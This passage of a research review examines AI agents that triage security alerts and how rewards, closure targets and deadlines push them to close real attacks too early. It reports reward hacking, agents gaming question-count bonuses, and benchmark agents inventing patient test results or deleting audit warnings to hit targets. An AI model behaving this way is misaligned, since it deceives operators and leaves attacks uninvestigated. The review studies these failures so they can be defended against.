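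When an agent wrongly closes an alert in a SOC that has a closure target, the target may not be the cause, because the agent might have closed the alert anyway. Self-Consistency closed 91.5% of the ALERT-BENCH alerts without a closure target, although only 82% were harmless. Telling it to "close at least 90% of alerts" could have changed nothing, and an operator might then have blamed that instruction for the 122 attack alerts it missed.

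## Experiments on how rewards and stated targets change what agents do

Agents close some attack alerts too early even without a target, so to show that an incentive matters, an experiment has to change the incentive while keeping the model and the alerts the same. Researchers can change the reward an agent gets during training or write a target into its instructions. They have tried changing the reward with triage agents, but the experiments with written targets used agents doing other kinds of tasks.

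### Two ways to train an agent

Developers usually start with a general-purpose model and train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model example alerts with answers they consider right and adjust it to make those answers more likely. The model learns to imitate the examples, including any mistakes in them.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program gives each one a score, called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model can discover behaviour that no training example showed. This is useful when the reward matches what the developers want, but risky when it doesn't.

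Two recent triage experiments used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model answers each alert several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that alert.

### A reward that favours closing below a 40% chance of attack

Canale trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on alerts from his simulated company. Before this training, the model closed 84% of the attack alerts in his tests. He first fine-tuned it on labelled alerts and then applied GRPO with this reward:

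| Verdict | Alert from an attack | Harmless alert |
|---|---|---|
| Benign (close the alert) | −1 | +1 |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 |

The reward also had terms for citing the right events as evidence, which the following calculation leaves out. If $p$ is the probability that an alert comes from an attack, the average scores are

$$\text{close: } (1-p) - p = 1 - 2p, \qquad \text{review: } 0.5p$$

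Closing an alert scores better than sending it to review when $1 - 2p > 0.5p$, or $p < 0.4$, where $p$ is the chance of attack. An agent that estimates a 30% chance would average 0.4 by closing the alert and 0.15 by sending it to review. Review is the best choice only between 40% and 50%, because above 50% the "malicious" verdict scores better.

Nobody would choose this threshold for a real SOC. With the invented costs used earlier, closing an alert made sense only if the probability of an attack was below 1 in 20,000. The threshold under this reward is $1/(L + 1.5)$, where $L$ is the penalty for closing an attack, so $L$ would have to be about 20,000 instead of 1 to match that.

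The mix of alerts also matters. A little over half of Canale's training alerts came from attacks, so a model that closed everything would have earned an average reward of about −0.1. If only 1% of alerts came from attacks, the same model would average 0.98, and a model that sent everything to review would average 0.005. A developer who used this reward on realistic traffic would give the agent a very strong incentive to close everything.

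### What the training did

Canale wanted to know how the model would handle attacks it had never met, so he left ten of his 26 attack types out of training. Four of these types reached the triage stage and produced 83 alerts. He also tested the models on 170 alerts from familiar attack types and 159 harmless alerts. The table shows the share of each that the models closed:

| Training | Unseen attack types | Familiar attack types | Harmless alerts |
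|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one pass | 36% | 11% | 89% |
| Supervised, two passes | 13% | 2% | 89% |
| One pass, then GRPO, run 1 | 86% | 34% | 99% |
| One pass, then GRPO, run 2 | 57% | 14% | 95% |
| One pass, then GRPO, run 3 | 67% | 17% | 94% |
| GRPO with a penalty for drifting from the supervised model | 71% | 17% | 95% |
| Run 2 with a penalty of 5 for closing an attack | 43% | 14% | 96% |
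| Run 3 with a penalty of 5 for closing an attack | 70% | 18% | 96% |

All six GRPO runs started from the model trained for one supervised pass, and all six made it close more attack alerts. Run 2 had the mildest effect of the three runs with the standard setup. It closed 9 more harmless alerts and 23 more attack alerts than the starting model. This would look like progress on a SOC's dashboard, because the autonomous closure rate went up and the investigation load went down.

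A second supervised pass, by contrast, cut wrong closures of unseen attacks by almost two-thirds, and the model still closed nearly the same share of harmless alerts. Canale therefore considers supervised training safer, with validation data used to decide when to stop. The comparison covers only one model with two passes, so another developer might see a smaller improvement.

Much of the result also depends on a single type of attack. In 56 of the 83 alerts for unseen attack types, someone had used emergency access privileges when there was no emergency. The model closed 25 of these after one supervised pass, 10 after two, and between 41 and 55 after GRPO. The effect might have been much smaller if Canale had held back different attacks.

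GRPO instead reduced wrong closures in another of Canale's experiments, in which the model saw every attack type during training. In a single run, they fell from 27% after one supervised pass to 16% after GRPO, while the share of harmless alerts closed stayed around 97%. When he left some attack types out of training, wrong closures of the types the model had trained on rose from 11% to between 14% and 34%.

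Canale suggests that the first model started with more wrong closures than the reward favours and the second with fewer, so GRPO moved them towards a similar level. This would explain both results, but he says that his runs do not establish it.

### Why a larger penalty did not clearly help

If the reward taught the model to close alerts, a larger penalty for closing attacks should reduce wrong closures. Canale tested this by repeating two of the runs with the penalty raised from 1 to 5, which lowers the threshold from 40% to about 15%. Wrong closures of unseen attacks fell from 47 to 36 out of 83 in one run and rose from 56 to 58 in the other.

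Part of the reason is how GRPO uses the scores. It subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model answers an attack alert eight times, closing it once and sending it to review seven times:

| | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score for closing | −1 | −5 |
| Score for each review | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Average score | 0.31 | −0.19 |
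| Closing score minus the average | −1.31 | −4.81 |
| Standard deviation | 0.53 | 1.94 |
| Signal used in training | −2.47 | −2.47 |

The larger penalty increases the standard deviation in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel out. The penalty can change what the model learns only in groups with at least three different scores. Such groups were probably uncommon, because only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups in each run had any differences to learn from.

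A security team that sees a heavy penalty for missed attacks in a reward function could wrongly conclude that training strongly discouraged missing them. Some versions of the algorithm skip the division by the standard deviation. With those versions, the signal in the example above would be −1.31 with the smaller penalty and −4.81 with the larger one. Canale did not test such a version on his alerts.

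The trained models also stopped giving useful confidence scores. Canale's supervised examples all had a confidence of 0.9, so every model he trained on them outputs 0.9 for every answer. His stricter closing policy requires a confidence of at least 0.9, a safeguard that has no effect on these models because they always meet it. Canale recommends leaving confidence out of the training examples and calculating it separately, for example from the probability the model assigns to its verdict.

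Because the model's reported confidence is constant, Canale also can't see $p$, the model's estimate of the probability that an alert is real. He suspects that the model learned to close alerts with $p$ below the 40% threshold, and that attacks of unseen types had the lowest $p$. He can't check this without knowing $p$, so he calls it a hypothesis.

His experiment gives fairly good evidence that GRPO with this reward can increase early closures. The evidence that the threshold caused the increase is weaker, because moving from supervised training to GRPO changed the training method as well as the incentive. A cleaner test would use GRPO throughout and change only the reward. The runs with the larger penalty came closest to this, but their results were inconsistent.

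### Why one training run is not enough

Canale's first three GRPO runs used the same starting model and reward, yet wrong closures of unseen attacks ranged from 57% to 86%. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found similar variation in *SimHack*, a much larger study of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. They recorded 325 training runs in which models wrote code in environments with known loopholes.

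Reinforcement learning could turn a rare hack into the model's main behaviour. How long this took varied between runs of the same setup, and a model that hacked more often at the start didn't always start hacking regularly sooner. By choosing a better order for the same training problems, Deng and colleagues nearly doubled how long a model could train before hacking became its main behaviour.

Coding loopholes are more clear-cut than early closures, because a program can usually detect that a model has overwritten a test. But a developer of triage agents should expect the same kind of variation between training runs. If one run produces an agent that rarely closes alerts about real attacks, the next run with the same reward may produce one that closes them more often.

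### Rewarding good questions

Zloof and colleagues also applied GRPO to a Qwen3-4B model, but they rewarded its questions instead of its verdicts. Their method, I2C-GRPO, gives a higher reward to questions that target findings near the top of a ranked checklist.

Suppose the checklist for a suspicious network connection has four findings:

1. Whether the attacker gained control of the server.
2. Whether the server contacted a known malicious machine.
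3. Whether the same source set off earlier alerts.
4. When the connection started.

The method weights each finding by the square of its position counted from the bottom of the list, so findings 1 to 4 have weights of 16, 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 30. A question that covers findings 1 and 4 scores 17/30, or 0.57. One that covers findings 2, 3 and 4 scores 14/30, or 0.47. With equal weights, the second question would score higher, at 0.75 against 0.50, because it covers more findings. The agent also gets a bonus of 0.2 for asking any question and 0.05 for using the right format.

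Zloof and colleagues trained models with different versions of this reward, which gives much better evidence about the reward than comparing a full investigation with a quick verdict. Here are the averages of three runs on alerts from an infiltration attack:

| Version | Steps per alert | F1 score | Missed-attack rate | Harmless alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 2.2 | 0.175 | 72% | 48% |
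| Bonuses only, no checklist | 4.7 | 0.244 | 65% | 38% |
| Checklist with equal weights | 3.9 | 0.675 | 40% | 4.4% |
| Checklist with squared weights | 3.9 | 0.731 | 35% | 3.4% |
| Squared weights, no bonus for questions | 3.2 | 0.610 | 42% | 8.0% |

With squared weights, the agent caught more attacks than with equal weights in the same number of steps, so the improvement came from better questions rather than more questions. The second row is a small case of metric gaming. When the agent got a bonus for asking questions but no credit for their content, its investigations became more than twice as long, yet it still missed about two-thirds of the attacks. A SOC that measured its agents' thoroughness by counting their searches could get the same result.

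Removing the bonus for questions shortened the investigations, but it did not always make the agent close alerts early. On the infiltration alerts, the agent missed more attacks and escalated more harmless alerts. On one set of alerts for denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers flood a service with traffic, it caught slightly more attacks but escalated 10% of the harmless alerts, up from 3%.

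I2C-GRPO training doesn't check whether the final verdict is right, so a developer can't use its reward to penalize missed attacks more than needless reviews. A separate model has to accept each verdict before an investigation ends, which may prevent some early closures, but the best version still missed about a third of the infiltration alerts. A developer could combine a reward for good questions with a realistic penalty for missed attacks, though the combination would need its own tests.

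### A bonus for finishing sooner

Neither triage experiment rewarded speed directly, but Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) did so for a different security task in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*. They trained a small agent to gain administrator access on practice computers, where a program could check whether it had succeeded. In the basic version, the agent received +1 for success and −1 for failure.

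Another version added a bonus for using fewer rounds, where a round is one response from the model together with the actions it triggers. The bonus was the unused share of the 20-round limit, so a success after 5 rounds scored 1.75 and a success after 15 rounds scored 1.25. A failed attempt earned no bonus, so the agent could not raise its score by failing quickly.

The bonus still seemed to hurt performance. At the end of training, the agent succeeded on 75% of attempts on practice computers it had not seen before, compared with 83% without the bonus. When the researchers added the bonus to a reward that already included a small incentive to save computing time, success fell from 87% to 79%. Each figure comes from 100 attempts, so chance could explain either 8-point drop, but it is less likely to explain both.

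Normann and colleagues suggest that the agent learned a shortcut. It often tried familiar methods in its first round, before it had any evidence that they would work. This helped when a familiar method fit. At the best point in training, the agent with the round bonus succeeded within five rounds 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the agent without it. The two were about equally successful within 20 rounds at that point, and the harm appeared with further training.

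Success on the training computers stayed high, so someone watching only the training scores would have missed the decline. Canale's models had a similar weakness, since they did worst on attack types that weren't in their training.

The incentive to save computing time did no visible harm. The agent with only this incentive finished at 87%, the best result of the four versions. But the incentive could add at most 0.1 to the reward, while the round bonus could add almost 1, so the experiment doesn't show whether computing time is a better thing to reward or whether the incentive was small enough to be safe.

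A speed bonus could do more damage in triage than in Normann and colleagues' experiment. They always knew whether the agent had succeeded, so they could withhold the bonus after every failure. A SOC usually doesn't know which closures were wrong, so an agent rewarded for low MTTR would collect the full bonus even when it closed an alert about a real attack. This is a prediction, since none of these experiments trained a triage agent on a speed reward.

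### Learning from analysts' past verdicts

SOCs rarely have the known answers that these training methods need, but they have thousands of tickets closed by analysts. An agent can learn from those tickets without any change to the model if someone puts the analysts' verdicts into its instructions.

*Inside Elastic's agentic SOC* describes how Elastic, which sells security software, uses AI agents in its own security operations center (SOC). For each new alert, the agents read how analysts closed cases from the same detection rule over the past 30 days. Elastic instructs the agents that the analyst's verdict "should be seen as the truth". It also gives them investigation guides and information about the employee involved. After these changes, the "correctness" of the agents' verdicts rose from 60% to 92%.

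Correctness here means agreement with the analyst who closed the case. Some of the improvement is probably real, because the agents had more relevant information. But an agent will also score as correct if it copies the analysts' early closures. If it raises the alarm on those cases instead, it will score as wrong, and the analysts' notes will then encourage it to be less suspicious next time.

Elastic gives the example of a rule that fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. Suppose three of those 48 were real attacks that hurried analysts had closed as false positives. The agent would read that 96% of the alerts were harmless, when the true figure was 90%, and the attacks it most needed to learn from would be mislabeled.

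The agents' verdicts can also influence the analysts. Elastic's analysts can now press a "Close Case: AI Correct" button, which fills in the closure notes and closes the case. If an analyst presses it without checking, the system records the agent's guess as a human verdict, which the agents may then treat as truth for the next 30 days. Agreement between agents and analysts could therefore rise even if accuracy did not. An independent review of some of the closed cases could show whether accuracy had also improved.

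*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) guards more carefully against missed attacks. The system, tested on alerts from a large company's SOC, keeps its triage rules in a written document. A language model revises the document after studying the agent's mistakes. The system then picks the most accurate version that catches every attack in a set of 100 past alerts. If no version does, all the alerts go to analysts.

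This approach doesn't require choosing a penalty for missed attacks. On one type of alert, stolen login credentials, accuracy on the 100 past alerts rose from 22% to 91% without missing any attacks. Chen and colleagues then tested the rules on 150 later alerts of each of four types. The agent caught every attack in three of the four tests and 81% in the other, where competing methods caught 49% to 58%. However, one of the four tests contained only five attack alerts, and an agent that missed a fifth of all attacks would still catch all five about a third of the time.

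The agent's answers were scored against analysts' everyday decisions, which Chen and colleagues note reflect one company's tolerance for risk, not universal truth. A perfect score therefore means that the agent escalated everything the analysts had escalated. If the analysts had wrongly closed an attack, the rule against missed attacks would not count closing it again as a miss, and the preference for accuracy would favour closing it.

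A larger collection of tickets doesn't correct labelling errors that come from a shared habit, such as closing all travel alerts near the end of a shift. These errors don't average out in a large dataset the way random mistakes tend to. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Ghifiardi, 2026) evaluated triage methods on 74,909 analyst-labelled alerts, but the test set contained only 503 distinct patterns. When so many alerts look alike, one bad habit can put the same wrong label on hundreds of tickets.

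### Agents that are told to hit a target

An operator can also tell an agent what numbers to reach. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests how agents respond when the target conflicts with the rules. Its benchmark, ODCV-Bench, has 40 scenarios in fields such as healthcare, finance and logistics.

In one scenario, an agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and has to invite at least 50 eligible people a day. Only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify. The other 25 have a test result of 10.5, just above the limit of 10. An honest agent would invite the 30 and report that it missed the target. One model, without evidence, labeled the 25 results as possible "data entry errors" and replaced them with invented ones that met the limit.

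The test covered twelve models, and the share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 63% for Grok 4.20. Some agents deleted warnings from audits or created empty files to satisfy a check. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5.5 had violations in 21% of runs, compared with 6% for its predecessor GPT-5.1. These models are no longer the newest, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the wide range suggests that the violation rate depends heavily on the model.

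Each scenario came in two versions. One told the agent it must achieve the result, and the other only described the result as desirable or important. Across all the models, agents broke the rules in about 34% of the mandatory versions and 29% of the softer ones. A SOC manager who changes "you must close 95% of alerts" to "we aim to close 95% of alerts" may therefore not reduce rule-breaking much.

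Li and colleagues also asked each model to judge its own transcripts afterwards. The eleven models that had broken rules called between 61% and 96% of those runs unethical. This is some of the best evidence that agents can pursue a target despite being able to recognise the violation. It doesn't show what the models recognised while working, because judging a finished transcript is a different and probably easier task.

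The benchmark has no version without a target, so it can't show how many of the violations the target caused. Other experiments suggest that agents' behaviour without such pressure varies widely. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), agents ran competing coffee businesses and tried to maximise their income. They had no specific sales or profit target, and none of them traded with or messaged its rival roaster. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), eight models doing economic tasks broke rules in 10% to 30% of cases when nobody had asked or pressed them to.

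That second experiment also varied the source of the pressure. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the rules in 14% of cases on its own, 31% when the user asked for a violation, and 27% when another character pushed for one. GPT-5.4 stayed between 9% and 11% in all three conditions. So a target might have a large effect on one triage agent and almost none on another. The paper also notes that a metric that leaves out a rule can weaken the rule without directly rewarding violations, much as MTTR can reward skipped checks even though it doesn't measure them.

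Deadlines could have a similar effect. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) argues that agents facing tight budgets and approaching deadlines may put finishing the task above safety rules, even if they behave well otherwise. An instruction such as "resolve alerts within two minutes" would create this kind of pressure.

A target can also cause problems when each agent stays within its own limits. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated customer-service department in which several agents can each pay compensation to the same customer. Each payment may be allowed, but the total can exceed the company's limit. In a SOC, several agents could each close one doubtful alert from the same attack. Each closure might look reasonable, but the analysts would never hear about the attack.

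### The missing test on triage agents

None of these experiments tested a triage agent that had been told its operators would judge it by MTTR or by the number of alerts it closed, and no published test seems to have done so. Lazer and colleagues measured their agent's time to triage, but compared the agent with a set of fixed rules, not with the same agent under a different target.

ODCV-Bench is a poor substitute for a test of alert triage because none of its scenarios involves security operations, and small changes in setting can greatly change how often models break the rules. In two scenarios with nearly the same statistical task, models broke the rules in 67% of runs when preparing a journal article and in 5% when preparing a grant application. The violations are also more obvious than closing an alert too early. Rewriting a patient's test result is clearly forbidden, while an agent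 that closes an alert after two searches instead of six may not have broken any rule.

The missing test would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could give one model a set of recorded alerts with known answers and change only one sentence in the model's instructions. One version would have no target, another would ask for closure within two minutes, and others would ask the agent to close 95% of alerts. The version without a target is essential because an agent may already close more than 90% of alerts without being told to.

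The researchers should also vary the share of alerts that are real attacks, so that the agent can sometimes reach the target honestly and sometimes has to close attacks or miss it. In the second case, a good agent would miss the target and say why. An agent that closes more attacks even when the target is easy to reach would be more worrying, because that would suggest that just mentioning the target makes it less careful.

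Such a test would need more attacks than some triage studies have used. The researchers would need about 290 independent attack alerts for each version of the instructions to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the missed-attack rate from 20% to 30%. They could probably use fewer if they gave every version the same alerts and compared the decisions on each alert.

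## Tests of rules that limit when an agent may close an alert

Operators can also restrict when an agent may close an alert, since some alerts would still be closed too early even without closure targets. Tsegai and colleagues built an agent that needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. Canale tested a fixed policy that sends some alerts to analysts regardless of the model's verdict.

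### How AIDA reaches a verdict

AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) divides triage among three language-model roles and an ordinary program that runs the searches. All four work from a shared record that they can add to but not alter.

1. The Strategist reads the alert and requests up to five searches. The program notes whether each search found records, found nothing or failed to run.
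2. The Strategist commits to a verdict of "attack" or "harmless", cites the entries that support it and states its confidence.
3. The Adversary checks this verdict against the record without seeing the Strategist's private reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the verdict or that something important is missing.
4. The Judge weighs the verdict and the objection. It escalates the alert, closes it or orders another round of searches, up to a limit of three rounds.

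The Judge must have concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. It can close one only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless or the investigation was complete enough to justify closure. It is also instructed to treat a missed attack as far worse than a needless escalation, and not to close an alert just because it found no related threats. The five weaker approaches in the benchmark had no such requirement for closing alerts and often closed attack alerts after searches that found nothing.

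Sometimes the evidence supports neither verdict, but in the last round the Judge must choose one anyway, even if its confidence is below 50%. Sending every unresolved alert to an analyst would be safer.

### A mailbox login

One test alert reported that a user, Rebecca Blake, had logged in to her mailbox from an address inside the company's network. The Strategist found seven successful logins from that address within three minutes. It judged this too fast for a person and, with 95% confidence, called it a scripted attack.

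The Adversary objected that the record showed no failed logins and no logins from outside the network. An email program that keeps reconnecting would look the same. The Strategist had also relied on the alert's "Valid Accounts" label, but the detection tool attaches that label to every successful login.

The Judge closed the alert, which was harmless, but nobody had confirmed that an email program was responsible. The Judge relied on the search being complete enough, which is weaker than positive evidence because the agent decides what counts as complete. An intruder with the password and control of that computer could have left similar records.

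### Results on the benchmark

Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with GPT-4.1 on the same 1,247 alerts as before. Here it is next to Direct-Prompt, the best of the five weaker approaches:

| | Direct-Prompt | AIDA |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts closed (of 225) | 91 (40.4%) | 7 (3.1%) |
| Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) | 1 | 12 |
| Investigation load | 10.8% | 18.4% |
| Cost per alert | $0.016 | $0.109 |

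AIDA's load is close to 18.0%, the minimum for an agent that catches every attack alert. Of the 95 extra alerts it sent to analysts, 84 were about attacks.

AIDA also ran more searches before closing an alert than before escalating one, with averages of 4.8 and 2.3. For searches that found records, the averages were 2.8 and 1.9. Part of this difference may arise because web scanning, the main attack in the sample, is quick to recognise.

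The sample's easy attacks also make AIDA look better than it is, since escalating every alert from the two web-error rules would have done slightly better than AIDA did. AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts that came from neither directory searches nor WordPress scanning. The team had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario.

A second scenario is therefore a useful check. About 6% of its 337 alerts came from attacks, and the intruder's activities included cracking passwords and stealing data. AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts and escalated two harmless ones. It missed an alert about a web address that appeared only once in a larger scan. The Strategist searched for that exact address and found only the original alert, and the other two roles accepted this incomplete evidence. With only 20 attack alerts, the true missed-attack rate could plausibly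 be anywhere from almost zero to 25%.

### What the separate roles contributed

To find out which roles mattered, the team removed some of them and reran 300 of the alerts. The counts below follow from the published rates:

| Roles | Attack alerts closed (of 54) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist only | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
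| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone missed no more attack alerts than the full system and used less than a fifth of the tokens. The Judge provided the clearest benefit. Without it, the Adversary made the final decision and escalated nine harmless alerts instead of one. The other differences from the full system could be due to chance, so the test does not establish that the Adversary helps.

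In the main test, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time closing a harmless alert that the Strategist would have escalated. It never stopped the Strategist from closing an attack alert. GPT-4.1 finished every investigation in one round, so the Judge's power to order more searches did not affect the results.

Most of the protection against early closure therefore seems to come from the Strategist, perhaps because of its instructions about missed attacks or the clearer record of empty and failed searches. The effect of the unequal evidence rule is unknown because no version removed only that rule.

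The number of errors depended heavily on the model. On the same 300 alerts, the small Qwen3.5 9B made as many errors of each kind as GPT-4.1, while the much larger GPT-OSS 120B closed 21 of the 54 attack alerts. Gemma4 31B closed none but escalated 31 harmless alerts. Llama 3.1 8B did worse than chance, closing 49 attack alerts and escalating 43 harmless ones. The extra rounds it ordered corrected 18 verdicts but made 33 correct ones wrong. A SOC that changes the model behind such an agent would need to retest the agent.

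### A policy that decides what the model may close

Canale left the model's reasoning alone and restricted what it could do. His pipeline keeps a risk score between 0 and 1 for each person, device or service. When a detection rule fires, the software updates the score:

$$r_{\text{new}} = 1 - (1-r)(1-w), \qquad w = \frac{s}{1 + f/10}$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the signal and $f$ is how many times a day the rule that produced it fires, so signals from rules that fire often count for less. A signal of strength 0.8 has a weight of 0.73 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.4 if it fires ten times. Some of the weight also passes to linked accounts and devices, and the risk halves every six hours.

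If two signals with weights of 0.6 and 0.5 arrive close together for one account, the risk rises to 0.6 and then to 0.8, which is enough to raise an alert. A third signal with a weight of 0.6 brings the risk to 0.92.

The policy sends any alert with a risk of at least 0.9 directly to analysts, along with rare and severe signals such as a program breaking out of its container. The model receives only the remaining alerts. It can close an alert only by labeling it benign with a stated confidence of at least 0.9, and every other alert goes to an analyst.

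Canale tested this with Gemini 4 on three simulated two-day periods. He then fixed the configuration and generated three new ones:

| | First three periods | Three new periods |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 209 | 216 |
| Detected before the model | 127 | 128 |
| Detected attacks left to the model's verdict | 25 | 23 |
| Attacks lost by the model | 0 | 4 |
| Share of all attacks that reached analysts | 61% | 57% |
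| False positives per day without the model | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| False positives per day with the model | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Losing none of 25 attacks is only limited evidence of a low loss rate, because a model with a true loss rate of 11% would do so about one time in twenty. Over all six periods, Gemini 4 lost 4 of the 48 attacks left to it, or 8%.

The model's judgement was still poor. In the first three periods, it closed 109 of the 395 attack alerts it saw. It lost no attacks in those periods only because each attack had another alert that stayed open. This was largely due to the scoring software that runs before the model, which passes risk between linked accounts and devices and so tends to produce several alerts per attack. In one period, Gemini 4 kept 67% of all attacks when it worked from this software and 37% when it worked from a simpler scoring system, with the same number of false positives.

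The limits on closing alerts also helped. When Canale let the model close any alert on a benign verdict with a confidence of 0.7, it missed four attacks in the first three periods instead of none, though false positives fell by about 2.5 a day.

Rules about closing alerts can't help with attacks that never raise one. Canale had tuned the detection rules on 16 of his 26 attack types. In the first three periods, 88% of attacks of those types reached analysts, compared with 17% of attacks of the other ten types. Gemini 4 did not change either figure.

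### Why confidence is a weak safeguard

The confidence limit did not restrain Canale's own fine-tuned models, which always output a confidence of 0.9. One of them missed 15 of the 25 attacks it was left to triage.

Unfamiliar attacks can also defeat a confidence limit. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) trained detectors on six families of web attack and tested them on a seventh. One family was path traversal, in which an attacker tries to reach files outside the folders a website is meant to share. Over ten training runs without path traversal examples, a detector called ModernBERT gave 37% to 60% of these requests less than a 5% chance of being an attack. It escalated nearly all the same requests when its training included that family. Without that training, a policy of closing alerts that the detector confidently rated harmless would have closed many of these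 attacks.

Text written by attackers can also cause an agent to close more alerts wrongly. For both reasons, a SOC should base at least part of its policy on something other than the model's self-assessment, as Canale's risk limit does.

### Better judgement and less authority

AIDA is meant to improve the model's decisions, while Canale's policy limits the damage from bad ones. AIDA gave little protection when the model was weak, as with Llama 3.1 8B. Under Canale's policy, even a model that closed every alert it was allowed to close would have left analysts with 102 of the 127 attacks detected in the first three periods.

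If an operator adds "close 95% of alerts" to AIDA's instructions, the Judge has to reconcile that target with the demand for strong evidence. Ordinary software enforces Canale's risk limit, so a target in the model's instructions cannot change that limit. The model could still respond by claiming high confidence more often, and a manager under pressure could raise the limit. Neither study tested its design under a closure target, so these are predictions.

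A SOC could use both designs, with AIDA investigating only the alerts that the policy allows it to close. Nobody seems to have tested the combination. It would probably help most with attacks that raise only one alert, since analysts would have no other alert to investigate if that one were wrongly closed.

### What caution costs

The main objection to these designs is that too many escalations bring back alert fatigue. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), which describes a triage system trained with reinforcement learning, argues that SOCs "bleed money not from missed attacks, but from wasted human attention". Yet its own design requires escalation when the system is very uncertain.

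The problem's severity depends on how many alerts there are and how many come from attacks. AIDA escalated 1.2% of the harmless alerts in its main test. At that rate, the SOC in the earlier example, with 1,000 alerts a day and 10 of them from attacks, would have about 12 needless escalations a day. These would take six hours of analysts' time at 30 minutes each, and almost half of the escalated alerts would come from attacks.

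At the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, the same error rate would produce about 280 to 1,570 needless escalations a day for a team of nine. Fewer than 1 in 100 escalations would involve a successful attack, so the analysts would be back to "99% false positives". Running AIDA on every alert would also cost about $2,600 to $14,600 a day. A site like this needs to filter and combine its alerts first, as Canale's pipeline does.

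A queue with many false alarms can still be worth analysts' attention. *ADR* (2026) describes a live system that looks for security problems in companies' use of AI agents. Analysts judged 49% of the sessions it sent them to be false positives, many of them cautious escalations of complex but harmless work, but 34% were real problems.

An unbearable alert queue can cause harm that lasts after the fatigue has passed. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) points out that maintainers respond to false positives by permanently narrowing the detection rules. An attack that the old rule would have caught might then raise no alert, so even a cautious triage agent would never see it.

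Over the nine days Canale scored, Gemini 4 removed about 118 false positives and missed four attacks, or about one attack for every 30 false positives removed. If each review costs $25, letting the model close alerts saves roughly $740 per missed attack, far less than the invented cost of $500,000 used earlier for a missed attack.

But the simulated company suffered about 47 attacks a day. If attacks were rarer and nothing else changed, the model would remove far more false positives for each attack it missed. At about one attack every two weeks, the benefit of removing false positives would equal the harm from missed attacks. A SOC that faces fewer attacks than this might reasonably let the model close alerts, but it should probably suspend automatic closure during an intrusion.

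Escalating more requests doesn't always make triage safer. Kisielewicz and colleagues estimated how detectors would handle a website with ten million requests a day, 10,000 of them path-traversal attacks. ModernBERT, which had not trained on such attacks, would escalate about 99,000 requests and close 6,509 of the attacks. Jev, a commercial model that estimates probabilities, would escalate about 61,000 and close only 248. Jev would also raise more false alarms directly, but its total load would still be lower. Its undisclosed training data may have included path-traversal attacks, so the gap might be smaller for an attack type new to both models.

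SOCs therefore need to limit both kinds of error. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, studied systems that match alerts to attack techniques and pass the doubtful ones to analysts. If a system decides a share $A$ of alerts by itself and gets a share $Q$ of those wrong, its wrong automatic decisions are a share

$$R = A \times Q$$

of all alerts. A limit on $R$ alone is easy to meet by never deciding anything. Li therefore adds a minimum for $A$. If $R$ is at most 1% and $A$ is at least 50%, then at most 2% of the automatic decisions are wrong.

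These two limits are still too weak for closing alerts. When 1% of alerts come from attacks, an agent that closes everything has an $A$ of 100% and an $R$ of 1%, so it meets both limits while missing every attack. A SOC should instead limit the missed-attack rate and the investigation load. It should apply the load limit when testing an agent on recorded alerts, because a daily limit would act as a closure quota.

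## What live deployments and vendor evaluations report

Working SOCs rarely know which alerts an agent should have escalated, whereas this was known in the tests of AIDA and Canale's policy. Studies of AI in live operation have mostly measured time saved, and none of those described here counted missed attacks.

### Microsoft's study of resolution times

The largest study comes from Microsoft, which sells the product studied. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) examines Security Copilot, an assistant that summarises incidents, explains malicious scripts and suggests responses. The researchers compared 89 organisations that had adopted it with 88 that had not, using 95,522 incidents from six months of 2024. They matched each adopter with a non-adopter that seemed equally likely to buy the product, based on industry, country and security software.

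They then compared how resolution times changed in the two groups:

$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{adopters' time after} \,/\, \text{adopters' time before}}{\text{non-adopters' time after} \,/\, \text{non-adopters' time before}}$$

If adopters went from 100 minutes to 63 while non-adopters went from 100 to 90, the reduction would be 30%. This method removes any trend that affects both groups equally, such as a quiet summer.

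The actual estimate was also 30%, but only from the third month after adoption. Adopters were 3% slower in the first month and 13% faster in the second, and chance could easily explain both differences. The third-month result was barely significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.049). Other versions of the analysis gave reductions of 23% to 34%, but several were not significant.

Bono and colleagues measure "mean time to resolution" from when an analyst first opens an incident, so it excludes time spent in the queue. They also exclude incidents that took more than 12 hours, because shift changes and other priorities often explain long delays. As a result, an attack wrongly closed after ten minutes makes the SOC look faster, while one investigated for two days is left out of the data. Raising the limit to two days gave a similar reduction in resolution time of 32%.

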